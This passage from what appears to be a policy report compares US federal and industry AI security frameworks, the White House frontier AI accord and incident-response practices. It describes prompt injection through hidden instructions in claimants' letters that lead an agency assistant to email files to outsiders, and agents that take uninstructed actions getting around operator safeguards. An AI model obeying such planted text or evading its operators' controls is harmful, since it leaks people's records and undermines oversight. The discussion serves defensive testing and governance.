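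FedRAMP's figures don't include the time these steps take. VA's *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) reminds staff that after winning a contract, cloud companies must still supply security and privacy documents for VA's own decision. It links to another memo on completing an ATO in 60 days. Even if VA always met that target, its part would take twice as long as FedRAMP's 30-day review.

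Agencies must also keep monitoring a service after they approve it. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO made 12 recommendations in June 2026 to State, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration. None of the three agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring and incident response for the cloud systems GAO examined. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* explains that FedRAMP can't force agencies to do this work because it isn't an enforcement body, and that it leaves enforcement to OMB, inspectors general and GAO.

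Some services on the marketplace have no agency monitoring them. According to FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Path*, FedRAMP labels these services so that a new customer knows to do its own evaluation. Sponsor-free certification could increase their number, since a company can now finish the process before it has a federal customer. The regular reports that 20x companies must publish would help only if someone reads them.

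FedRAMP exists so that agencies can reuse its work, but it is also hard to tell how often they do. FedRAMP counted 350 new ATOs that reused an existing approval in fiscal 2025. It stopped showing reuse figures publicly on July 17, 2026, according to its changelog. In November it said agencies were already using the pilot services widely but that it lacked the data to show this.

Perplexity's certification made it possible for GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its platform. But faster certification can't provide the authorizations to operate (ATOs) that Agriculture's inspector general found missing, because only the department can authorize its own systems.

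## Industry frameworks and AI developers' pledges

FedRAMP accepts SOC 2, a private audit of a company's security practices, as a route to its entry-level certification, so industry standards already affect what federal agencies can buy. These standards matter even more to companies that don't sell to the government, since no federal law sets general security rules for AI. Six large AI companies have also made commitments to the White House about how they will oversee their most advanced models. Most of these standards and commitments are voluntary, and they differ more in who checks compliance.

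### Four industry frameworks

| Framework | What it is | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system standard | Policies, named roles, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, reviews by management | Independent certification companies |
| AI Controls Matrix | A catalog of controls | 243 control objectives in 18 areas | The company itself or an outside assessor |
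| OWASP's Top 10 lists | Lists of common weaknesses | Nothing formal; developers use them to look for flaws | Nobody |
| MITRE ATLAS | A catalog of attack methods | Nothing formal; testers use it to plan realistic attacks | Nobody |

Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers how a company manages its AI work, from setting a policy to correcting problems. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company must state which ones it uses and explain why it left out the rest. Certification normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

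The certificate covers the company's process, not any particular product. If the vendor of the benefits agency's assistant has one, an auditor has seen that the vendor assesses its AI risks and follows up on them, but the auditor may never have tested whether the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a letter. Companies also choose which parts of their business to certify, so the agency should check that the certificate covers the team that makes the assistant.

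The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. Like NIST's SP 800-53, it lists specific safeguards. A vendor can answer a questionnaire based on the matrix and publish the answers in the alliance's registry, which helps buyers compare vendors. But the answers are self-reported, and defense contractors have misreported their compliance in self-assessments even with contracts at stake.

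OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its list of web security flaws, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. The list also includes "excessive agency", or giving a model more access or freedom than its task requires. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, publishes ATLAS, which breaks attacks on AI into steps and includes real cases.

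A tester could use the OWASP list to decide which weaknesses to look for in the assistant, and ATLAS to work out how an attacker would exploit them. But a vendor that says it "follows OWASP" tells the agency very little, because the list has no passing score. The agency should ask which weaknesses the vendor tested for and what it found.

### How many companies go beyond a policy

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 600 organizations worldwide that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 63 percent had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. Among those with a policy, 34 percent regularly audited for AI tools that staff used without approval. These figures suggest that only about one in eight of the organizations had both a policy and regular audits.

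These organizations had all suffered a breach, so they may be worse at security than most. A company that doesn't audit for unsanctioned AI could also have other safeguards. IBM sells security and AI governance products, which gives it a reason to publicize the gap.

In the report, 97 percent of the organizations that reported a breach of an AI model or application said they lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't show that the lack of controls caused the breaches. For that, you would need to know how many organizations without an AI breach also lacked them, and it could easily be most of them.

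Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance trade group, describes similar problems in critical infrastructure. Security chiefs from defense, energy, health care, financial services and information technology reported the gaps they had run into. The alliance then used AI tools to identify eight findings common to the five sector reports.

Companies in all five sectors were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. Companies in one sector described a well-funded program with review boards that still couldn't keep up. Across all five, companies thought annual assessments were a poor fit for systems that change between reviews. They also thought most of the risk came from what surrounds a model, such as its permissions, tools and data connections. Most of the controls they needed were extensions of work their security teams already did, which is also NIST's view.

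Clinton gives no sample sizes, so a finding could reflect three companies in a sector or three hundred. Using AI tools to find the common ground may also have hidden disagreements. Security chiefs in all five sectors preferred incentives to uniform mandates, which is unsurprising because they would have to carry out the mandates. The finding about access is more convincing because it fits what NIST and OWASP recommend.

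The security chiefs also agreed that boards should be accountable for AI and that this accountability "must rest on evidence rather than assurances", but they didn't settle who should get to see it.

### Bank examiners can ask for proof

Banks already have outside examiners who can demand evidence. In 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, wrote a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI. It has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

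The OCC's main principle is that a bank may need stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, however advanced the technology is. For example, a simple program that can send payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal memos. Sorting systems by potential harm is more practical than sorting them by technical sophistication.

As written, the framework is mild. It gives examiners considerations to apply with judgment, directs them not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and leaves most older types of models under existing guidance. The OCC expects to update it regularly.

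Its force comes from the examiners' existing powers. They can inspect a bank's records and question its staff, and the assurance heading directs them to evidence that controls keep working, including tests, documentation and internal audits. If a bank says its customer service assistant can't move money, an examiner can ask for the assistant's account permissions and latest test results. If that evidence is poor, the OCC can use its general powers over unsafe banking to order the bank to fix the problem.

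Examination findings are confidential, so the public won't learn which banks did badly. Examiners have also had little time to use the framework. But a bank that exaggerates its safeguards takes a risk, because examiners may well check them.

### The White House accord

AI developers face no comparable examiner. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six signatories. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the text, which calls for four layers of controls and audits:

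1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. **An internal team.** The team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This organization independently assesses whether the controls work.
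4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which some staff run the controls, others check them and auditors report separately to the board. But government examiners also inspect banks. Under the accord, the findings go to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers includes reporting them to the government or the public.

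*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so Free Press Journal overstates it by describing the four layers as mandated. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

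David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei's description was better, because the accord set no deadlines when the companies signed it and didn't define an independent auditor, so nobody could have said in September what would count as breaking it.

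### Ten practices for handling incidents

Less than three weeks later, NIST, NSA and CISA issued more detailed advice on what a developer should do when an AI agent oversteps its instructions. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also help those that deploy them.

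| Stage | Practices | Related CSF 2.0 functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organizational readiness | Govern, identify, protect |
| Detect | Monitoring; checking that the monitors work | Detect |
| Respond | Collecting evidence; stopping the activity | Respond |
| Recover | Checking safeguards before work resumes | Recover |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; sharing information publicly | Respond (which includes communication) |

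Many of the recommendations are labeled with codes for outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0. For example, the advice to run drills is labeled ID.IM-02, which covers learning from tests and exercises, and the recommendation to limit an agent's access is labeled PR.AA-05, which includes least privilege. A company that already uses the CSF can therefore give each task to the team that handles the matching outcome. But the codes don't make compliance easier to judge, since a company could hold one short drill a year and say it had followed the advice.

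NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent gets around its operator's policies or safeguards by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take. They also define near misses, which is sensible because companies can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

If an attacker tricks an agent with a hidden instruction, the agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so the attack isn't primarily a control incident. The hidden lines in claimants' letters to the benefits agency would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction is logical, but in the first few hours a security team may not know whether the agent misbehaved by itself or followed a planted instruction. It would be safer to use the same response plan for both and decide on the label later.

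NSA's press release describes control incidents more narrowly than the practices do, as actions with real-world impacts. Under the practices, an event can be an incident even if it affects no one outside the company. A developer that followed the press release could leave out internal incidents that might have warned it of something worse. The press release also strongly encourages all organizations that use AI to adopt the practices, a much wider audience than the practices were written for.

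Three of the ten practices concern reporting, which the voluntary framework from June's executive order had neglected. NIST's workshop slides from May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), help explain why there is more than one reporting practice. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers, governments and civil society, so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about a particular event. A company might want to tell the government quickly and in confidence, then publish a more careful account once it understands what happened.

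Officials have been stricter about reporting than the word "voluntary" suggests. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same week, after an incident involving an Anthropic test model, the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies. Yet the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15.

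Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is due to build a system through which developers can warn the government early about breaches and similar problems. Companies would still need to know how serious an incident must be before they report it, and how soon they must do so. The October practices leave companies to set their own criteria and list severity scores as an area for future work.

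### What the signatories have done since

On December 3, 65 days after the signing, the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. The list now names SpaceX instead of xAI, both of which are Elon Musk's companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the commitments.

| Date | Commitment | Layer of the accord |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Internal team |
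| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Board committee |

The dates are an improvement because anyone can now ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. A company could meet the commitment by signing a contract on December 31 and receive its first findings a year later.

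The order of the dates is also a little strange, because companies must hire an auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditor to check against. An experienced auditor could use that month to spot a weak standard before it takes effect. But companies would also be tempted to ask their auditors to help write the standards, and the auditors would then be checking their own work.

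The board committee could meet the day the standards take effect, when there would be little to review. Companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The same article quotes the White House as saying the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, however, the auditor assesses whether the company's own monitoring works. An outside firm that monitored the models every day would become part of the controls, and someone else would have to audit it. The difference may just be loose wording in a short statement, but the companies should settle the auditor's role before they sign contracts.

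The six companies have adopted the accord, but none of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it's too soon to look for execution.

OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, critics argue that the two companies depend too heavily on a small group of little-known organizations and ask why they don't use established security firms. Both companies could arguably meet the December 31 commitment by giving an existing evaluator a new contract. That might be a good choice, since an organization that has spent years testing models probably knows more about their behavior than a general security firm does. But the accord gives outsiders no way to tell whether a company chose an evaluator on merit or just for convenience.

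Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also working on their own standards body, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the plan to a July essay in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

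FINRA is a private organization that writes rules for stockbrokers and punishes those who break them. It is a good model for an industry that changes quickly, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and must approve most of its rules. A self-regulatory body without a government supervisor would have FINRA's flexibility but lack much of the reason people trust it.

The government's own plans should become clearer in February. The task force has 120 days to work out how to handle AI, from October 15, when it adopted its charter, to February 12, 2027. One of its working groups deals with the accord. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were to lead it, but the White House replaced Cairncross in November.

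### Speed without verification

People who favor voluntary terms argue that AI changes too quickly for ordinary rulemaking, and some dates support them. The October practices came out about five months after NIST's workshop on AI incidents, while NIST's first AI overlay still had no public draft. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a mistake in an overlay would be harder to undo. But NIST can issue a new version of the ten practices without waiting for Congress if an incident shows that one of them is wrong.

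Companies can also loosen voluntary terms as quickly as they can improve them. A developer that disliked its auditor's early findings could narrow the scope of the next audit, and nothing in the accord would stop it. Agencies can loosen compulsory programs too. The Defense Department suspended outside assessments of its contractors four months before they were due to become mandatory, but it had to announce the suspension.

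The accord calls for outside checks, but the objection is that nobody has to ensure their quality. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, because the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would benefit from rules that favored accredited firms. The argument still holds up, because an auditor that helped design the controls, or agreed not to look at the riskiest ones, could write a favorable report without making a false statement.

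Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and independent review of their work. Reports would have to state what the auditor examined and left out. Desai also warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford the process, which is a reason to match the depth of an audit to the danger of the model.

All of this could be done on voluntary terms. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, yet companies can't certify themselves under it. The accord's signatories could agree on fixed rules for auditors and still change their technical controls as often as they liked. They could publish each auditor's name, the scope of the audit and its completion date without revealing anything that would help an attacker. The full findings could go to the government in confidence, as banks' examination reports do.

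The accord calls for companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but none of its four layers requires a company to delay a model's release until it has fixed them. If an auditor reports a serious flaw a week before a launch, the company's executives and directors will have to decide whether to wait while their competitors keep releasing models.

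## Where the requirements agree and where they conflict

A company that has signed the White House accord may also sell AI to civilian agencies through FedRAMP and to the Defense Department. All three call for monitoring, but on different schedules and with different evidence. Agencies have even more requirements to track. GAO counted 94 related to AI as of July 2025, before Congress passed section 1513 and before the 2026 rules on patching, logging and cloud services.

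The table compares how the main texts treat seven common safeguards.

| Safeguard | Text | Whom it binds | By when | What counts as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | OMB's M-25-21 | Civilian agencies | Every year | A published list of AI uses |
| Inventory | BOD 26-04 | Civilian agencies | December 7, 2026 | Tags on every machine that outsiders can reach |
| Least privilege | SP 800-53 (AC-6) | Agencies with systems rated moderate or high | Before the ATO | An assessor's findings |
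| Least privilege | CMMC, using SP 800-171 | Defense contractors that hold controlled unclassified information | In force | Mostly self-assessment |
| Supply chain | OMB's M-25-22 | Civilian agencies, which pass terms on to vendors | Solicitations from September 30, 2025 | Contract terms and regular checks |
| Supply chain | Section 1513 | Developers and hosts of AI that the Defense Department acquires | No deadline | Not settled |
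| Testing | OMB's M-25-21 | Civilian agencies with high-impact AI | April 3, 2026 | Test records and an impact assessment |
| Testing | June executive order | Nobody; developers of covered frontier models can volunteer | Up to 30 days before early partners get the model | Results on a classified benchmark |
| Testing | White House accord | Nobody; six AI companies have signed | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026 | An audit that the accord doesn't define |
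| Logging | OMB's M-26-14 | Civilian agencies | Plans due after CISA releases its model design | A five-level maturity scale |
| Monitoring | FedRAMP 20x | Cloud companies that want certification | From the application onward | Automated checks and an outside assessment |
| Monitoring | ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that choose certification | Every year | An auditor's certificate |
| Incident reporting | October incident practices | Nobody; the advice is mainly for developers of highly capable agents | No binding deadline | The company's own account |

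NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile have no rows because they bind nobody and neither is final.

OMB and CISA use the same name for different requirements. OMB requires a list of AI uses, while CISA requires a list of machines that outsiders can reach. An AI use can run on several machines and share them with other uses, so an agency has to link the two lists before it can tell which of its high-impact uses depend on an unpatched server. Many agencies can't yet do this reliably. Nick Marinos, who directs GAO's cybersecurity work, said many agencies still lack a comprehensive understanding of their AI inventories, according to GovCIO Media's *Agencies Need Real-Time Visibility to Keep Pace With AI Risks*.

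### Shared controls, words and evidence

The frameworks agree more on which safeguards to require than on terminology or acceptable evidence. Least privilege, for example, is AC-6 in NIST's catalog, part of outcome PR.AA-05 in the Cybersecurity Framework, and one of the requirements for defense contractors. OWASP's warning about "excessive agency" describes what happens without it. An engineer who restricts an AI assistant's account has done most of the technical work for all four.

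But agencies that require the same control can still disagree on its details. In 2020, GAO looked at the rules that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service and the Social Security Administration set for states that receive their data. These rules often had conflicting parameters, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. If one agency wanted accounts to lock after three failed logins and another after five, a state could follow the stricter rule. Complying would be harder if one agency required the state to delete a record after a year and another required it to keep the record for three.

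Federal frameworks share the term "high-impact" but define it differently. Under the Commerce Department's security standard, a "high-impact" system is one where a breach would do severe harm. OMB calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for an important decision. An assistant that reads sensitive files but only fixes grammar could therefore be a high-impact system without being high-impact AI, and officials discussing it could misunderstand each other without noticing at first.

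On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on AI agents and is meant to give later standards "a common language". Comments are open until December 18. Industry representatives have also discussed the need for common terms. GAO held a panel with seven representatives of industry organizations in September 2025, and one idea raised was to standardize terminology. Shared definitions would prevent some misunderstandings, but they wouldn't make anyone accept another organization's test results.

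Evidence is what the frameworks have least in common. FedRAMP is the main exception. Agencies can reuse its package on a cloud service, though each must still authorize its own system. In the 2020 review, none of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating its assessments of states with the other three. A state could pass one agency's assessment and then have to show the same accounts and logs to the next agency.

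AI makes this harder because assessors don't agree on the tests. In November 2026, GAO reported that no widely accepted criteria exist for evaluating what generative AI can do in cyberattack or defense. One agency might try ten hidden instructions on an assistant, while another might try a thousand. Both could honestly report that it passed, but the second agency would be right to ask for more evidence before relying on the first one's result.

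### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. To make one, someone splits the first framework into separate requirements, searches the second for passages on the same subject and lists the pairs. A careful author also notes how fully each match covers the requirement and what is missing.

Two passages matched in a crosswalk deal with the same subject, but meeting one doesn't necessarily satisfy the other. Suppose one framework requires an agency to check every account's permissions each quarter, and another requires it to have a policy on checking permissions. A crosswalk would reasonably pair them, but an agency could meet either requirement without the other, by writing a policy and not doing the checks or by doing the checks without a written policy.

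NIST's crosswalks contain some loose matches. One compares its AI Risk Management Framework with a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. Outcome Govern 1.6 of the framework calls for a way to inventory an organization's AI systems, with resources that reflect its risk priorities. NIST pairs it with five ISO passages on documenting resources such as data, tools, computing and staff. A company could document all of these for its résumé screener and still have no list of its other AI systems. In the next row, NIST pairs a process for safely retiring AI systems with a passage on operating and monitoring them. A company can monitor a model for years without planning how to shut it down.

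Another NIST crosswalk covers ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing an AI system's impact, in much less detail. NIST matches all of Govern 1, which covers an organization's AI risk policies and procedures, to three clauses, one of them titled "General". Govern 2 calls for staff training and clear responsibilities, but NIST matches it to clauses on allocating responsibilities and on approval, and neither heading mentions training. The table can help readers find the relevant part of the standard, but it is risky to use as a compliance checklist.

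The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a nonprofit, compared a broader set of documents in a crosswalk that West, Hubbard and Friedman organized around the four functions of NIST's AI framework: govern, map, measure and manage. They separated operational frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify, from governance texts, such as White House orders and the international Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. They concluded that the two groups complement each other.

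A declaration signed by governments can explain why testing matters, but an engineer can't test a server against it, which is a good reason not to look for one-to-one matches between the groups. West and colleagues found a gap in earlier comparisons, particularly on technical controls. The four functions are too broad to fill that gap alone, because two frameworks can both cover "measure" at length and still require tests that have nothing in common.

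Scores make the missing parts easier to see. The Open Security Architecture project has estimated how much of other frameworks the SP 800-53 controls cover:

| | AI Controls Matrix | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements compared | 243 | 37 |
| Average coverage | 74.4% | 53.0% |
| Full (85–100%) | 37 | 0 |
| Substantial (65–84%) | 161 | 11 |
| Partial (40–64%) | 43 | 18 |
| Weak (1–39%) | 2 | 8 |

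According to Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, an agency with every relevant SP 800-53 control in place would still have to check at least 206 of the matrix's 243 requirements for gaps. Coverage counts as "full" from 85 percent, so a requirement with that rating can still have gaps. The percentages are expert judgments and are less precise than their decimal places suggest.

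The lower score for the ISO standard makes sense because much of it is about management rather than security. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* gives AI policy as an example. SP 800-53 already requires security policies and plans, but the ISO standard requires a policy specifically about AI. An agency that noticed this gap could probably close it by adding a few pages to an existing policy.

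OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released on September 1, takes a more practical approach. It starts from 51 known weaknesses in generative AI, rather than one framework's requirements, and matches them to controls in 25 frameworks. An agency worried about hidden instructions can look up that weakness and see which of its existing controls might help. The agency would still have to test whether those controls stop the attack on its own assistant.

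### One assistant, many documents

Suppose the benefits agency upgrades its assistant. The old version drafted letters for caseworkers to send. The new one reads a claimant's file, identifies missing documents and emails the claimant to request them, without a caseworker approving each message. It runs on a commercial model in the vendor's cloud.

The agency might not have asked for the upgrade. In its April 2026 report on AI purchases, GAO found that companies sometimes introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific AI requirements. Either way, the agency has to work out which documents apply to the email feature.

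| Document | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| FISMA and NIST's Risk Management Framework | Yes. The agency needs an ATO that covers the new email access |
| M-25-21 | Yes for the inventory. The minimum practices apply if the use is high-impact |
| M-25-22 | Yes, if the solicitation came out on or after September 30, 2025, or the agency has since renewed or extended the contract |
| BOD 26-04 and M-26-14 | Yes, for patching and logs |
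| FedRAMP | Yes, for the vendor's cloud service |
| October incident practices | Voluntary, and mainly for organizations that train or test more autonomous agents |
| Cyber AI Profile | Voluntary, and still a draft |
| June order's early-access review; White House accord | Not for the agency, though the model's developer may take part |
| Section 1513, NSPM-11, CMMC | No, because this isn't a defense or national security system |

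The hardest question in the table is whether the use is high-impact, because the answer can depend on how the agency uses the same email software. If caseworkers decide every claim themselves and treat the emails as reminders, the use may not be high-impact. But if the agency closes a claim when the claimant doesn't send what the email requested, the assistant's assessment of what was missing looks very much like a principal basis for a decision about benefits.

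The most useful piece of evidence would be a dated record of the least-privilege test, in which an assessor asks the system for a stranger's file and hides an instruction in a letter. Because the new version can send email, the instruction should tell the system to email the file to an outside address. The assessor should also save a copy of the account's permissions and record what the system blocked and what appeared in the logs.

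For the ATO, this record shows whether AC-6 works. It supplies part of the security monitoring that OMB wants for high-impact AI, and can be one of the regular checks in the vendor's contract. It also fits the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, which recommend testing an agent's controls before relying on them. If the assessor can use the logs to reconstruct every file the assistant opened, the test is also evidence that the agency could investigate a real leak.

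To serve all these purposes, the record has to satisfy the strictest reader. An official deciding on the ATO may want to know who ran the test, while a contract manager may care more about the model version. Recording both takes a minute during the test but could be impossible six months later.

The test doesn't cover everything. These duties need separate work:

- **Accuracy:** the assistant might email the right person and ask for the wrong document. OMB's testing practice is mainly about this kind of failure.
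- **People's rights:** if the use is high-impact, claimants need a way to appeal, and the agency needs an impact assessment and trained staff.
- **Patching:** the account could have perfect permissions on a server with a serious flaw.
- **Vendor terms:** no test of the account will show whether the vendor trains its models on claimants' files, so the contract has to forbid it.
- **The vendor's own security:** the agency relies on the FedRAMP package here and can't easily repeat the work.

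The email feature also creates a problem that access limits can't solve. The agency can restrict the assistant to emailing addresses in claimants' files, which would stop it from sending records to a stranger. But because it must be able to email claimants, a hidden instruction could still make it send one a false deadline. To catch that, the assessor would need to read the messages as well as check where they went.

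### What brings a system under each rule

The frameworks' requirements depend on different features of a system, so one change can add a duty under one framework without changing what the others require.

| Change to the assistant | What the rule looks at | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| It starts recommending who qualifies for benefits | Use | OMB's minimum practices apply |
| The developer builds a much more capable model for it | Capability | The developer may offer the model for early government testing |
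| A contractor opens its server to the internet | Network | Some patching deadlines become shorter |
| The agency adds medical records to the files it can read | Data | The system may need a higher security rating and more controls |

These differences are mostly reasonable. A patching rule should depend on whether an attacker can reach the machine, and a rule about fair decisions should depend on how officials use the output. But someone might check one trigger and assume the answer applies to all of them. A project manager who hears that the assistant "isn't high-impact" might conclude that it needs little security, even though it can open every medical record in the agency.

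A classified network is a special case because moving a system there mostly replaces the system's rules instead of adding to them. Anyone who copies the civilian assistant to such a network can reuse the technical tests, but an official there will have to decide whether those tests are strict enough.

### Different incidents, different clocks

The federal legal definition of a security incident covers events that, without lawful authority, threaten an information system or its information, as well as violations of security or acceptable use policies. The October practices define a control incident by what an AI agent does without instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident.

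Three things could go wrong with the assistant:

- It emails one claimant's file to another without anyone telling it to. This is probably both kinds of incident.
- It does the same because of a hidden instruction. This is an ordinary cybersecurity incident.
- It tries to send the file, but the account's limits block it. This could be a near miss under the October practices.

A control incident can also fall outside cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA mention agents that make unauthorized payments or move physical equipment. The broad second half of the legal definition might still cover some of these incidents, because an unauthorized payment could well violate an acceptable use policy.

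Companies that run critical infrastructure already have to deal with competing definitions for ordinary cyberattacks. Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) compares three rules from agencies within the Department of Homeland Security, two of which weren't final in June:

| Agency | Status in June 2026 | Where cyber incident reports go | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast Guard | In force since July 2025 | National Response Center | "Without delay" |
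| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Proposed | CISA | 24 hours |
| CISA | Proposed | CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment |

Some maritime pipeline operators could fall under all three rules. If an AI agent opened the wrong valve after a break-in, staff might have to compare three definitions while still trying to close it. A 2023 report counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements in effect across 22 agencies, and 52 including proposals, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq.

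### How long proof stays good

Evidence that satisfies one framework can be too old for another, even when both require the same control. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be three years old, while FedRAMP 20x requires a package checked within the past seven days and BOD 26-04 requires agencies to track exposed machines continuously.

Continuous checks suit facts that software can read, such as whether an AI assistant's account has permission to email outsiders. They're less useful for judgments that software can't make, such as whether an appeals process is fair. Frameworks that cover both should probably set a different schedule for each, because a shared schedule would make one of the checks worse.

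Whether a framework is legally binding is a poor guide to how much a buyer should trust a compliance result. Outside auditors check compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary, while defense contractors mostly assess themselves under a mandatory program.

### Whether to harmonize the rules

Harmonization means developing and adopting more consistent standards and regulations. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) cites the White House's view that harmonization can improve security at a lower cost. Federal law and a 2024 presidential memorandum made the Office of the National Cyber Director responsible for coordinating this work. GAO found in 2026 that the office and other agencies had made limited progress.

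In November, GAO returned to the subject with *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), which is mainly about how attackers and defenders use AI, though some of its findings also matter to an agency securing an assistant. GAO reviewed research, interviewed agencies, academics and companies, and held a multiday meeting of experts. Multiple experts named fragmented regulation and insufficient data sharing as key challenges, and also pointed to outdated frameworks.

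The assessment sets out 16 policy options under four goals. One option, "Harmonize cybersecurity requirements", falls under the goal of closing gaps in guidance and practice, along with options on sharing threat information, reducing privacy risks and applying basic security measures better. GAO calls the options a menu of alternatives, so it isn't recommending that the rules be merged.

Geller (2026) reported in September, in *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, that representatives of three infrastructure sectors complained that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult. Their complaint is credible, though regulated companies have an interest in calling rules they dislike redundant.

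There is a case for keeping some differences. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how many facilities would fall under all three Homeland Security rules, and that harmonizing them might remove the benefits of reporting designed for one sector. The Coast Guard declined to adopt CISA's definition of a serious incident because it saw the two rules' purposes as complementary but distinct. A harbor official who may need to stop a ship can't wait 72 hours for a report, even if that delay is acceptable to a CISA analyst studying trends.

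A single AI security standard strict enough for a model that helps plan military operations would be far too expensive for a benefits office, and one designed for the benefits office would leave the military exposed. Separate rules also limit the damage from a bad one and let one program improve on another's. If every program had to use the same text, FedRAMP would have needed every other program's agreement before adopting its stricter rule on automated attacks.

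*AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency* (Healey and Pearl, 2026) still favors smarter regulations but argues that harmonizing them has never been less important, because AI can do much of the compliance work, particularly where rules are duplicative or burdensome. This is persuasive for paperwork, since a model could turn the assistant's test record into an ATO document, a contract report and a questionnaire in a few minutes.

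AI helps less with rules that truly conflict. It can point out that one agency requires a record to be deleted and another requires it to be kept, but it can't change either rule. It could also make weak evidence look better. If nobody tested the assistant, five offices would each receive a well-written form containing the same untested claim.

The best candidates for harmonization are the parts of the requirements that don't depend on an agency's mission: names for attacks, file formats, and the basic facts in a test record or incident report. Deadlines and levels of protection should differ when the possible harm does. Under CISA's proposed reporting rule, a company that already reports to another regulator could skip the report to CISA if the existing one is substantially similar in content and timing and the regulator has a formal agreement to share it with CISA. Agencies could likewise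 accept another agency's AI test result when it covers the same model version, permissions and attacks, and test only what differs.

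## Why execution lags and how long it takes

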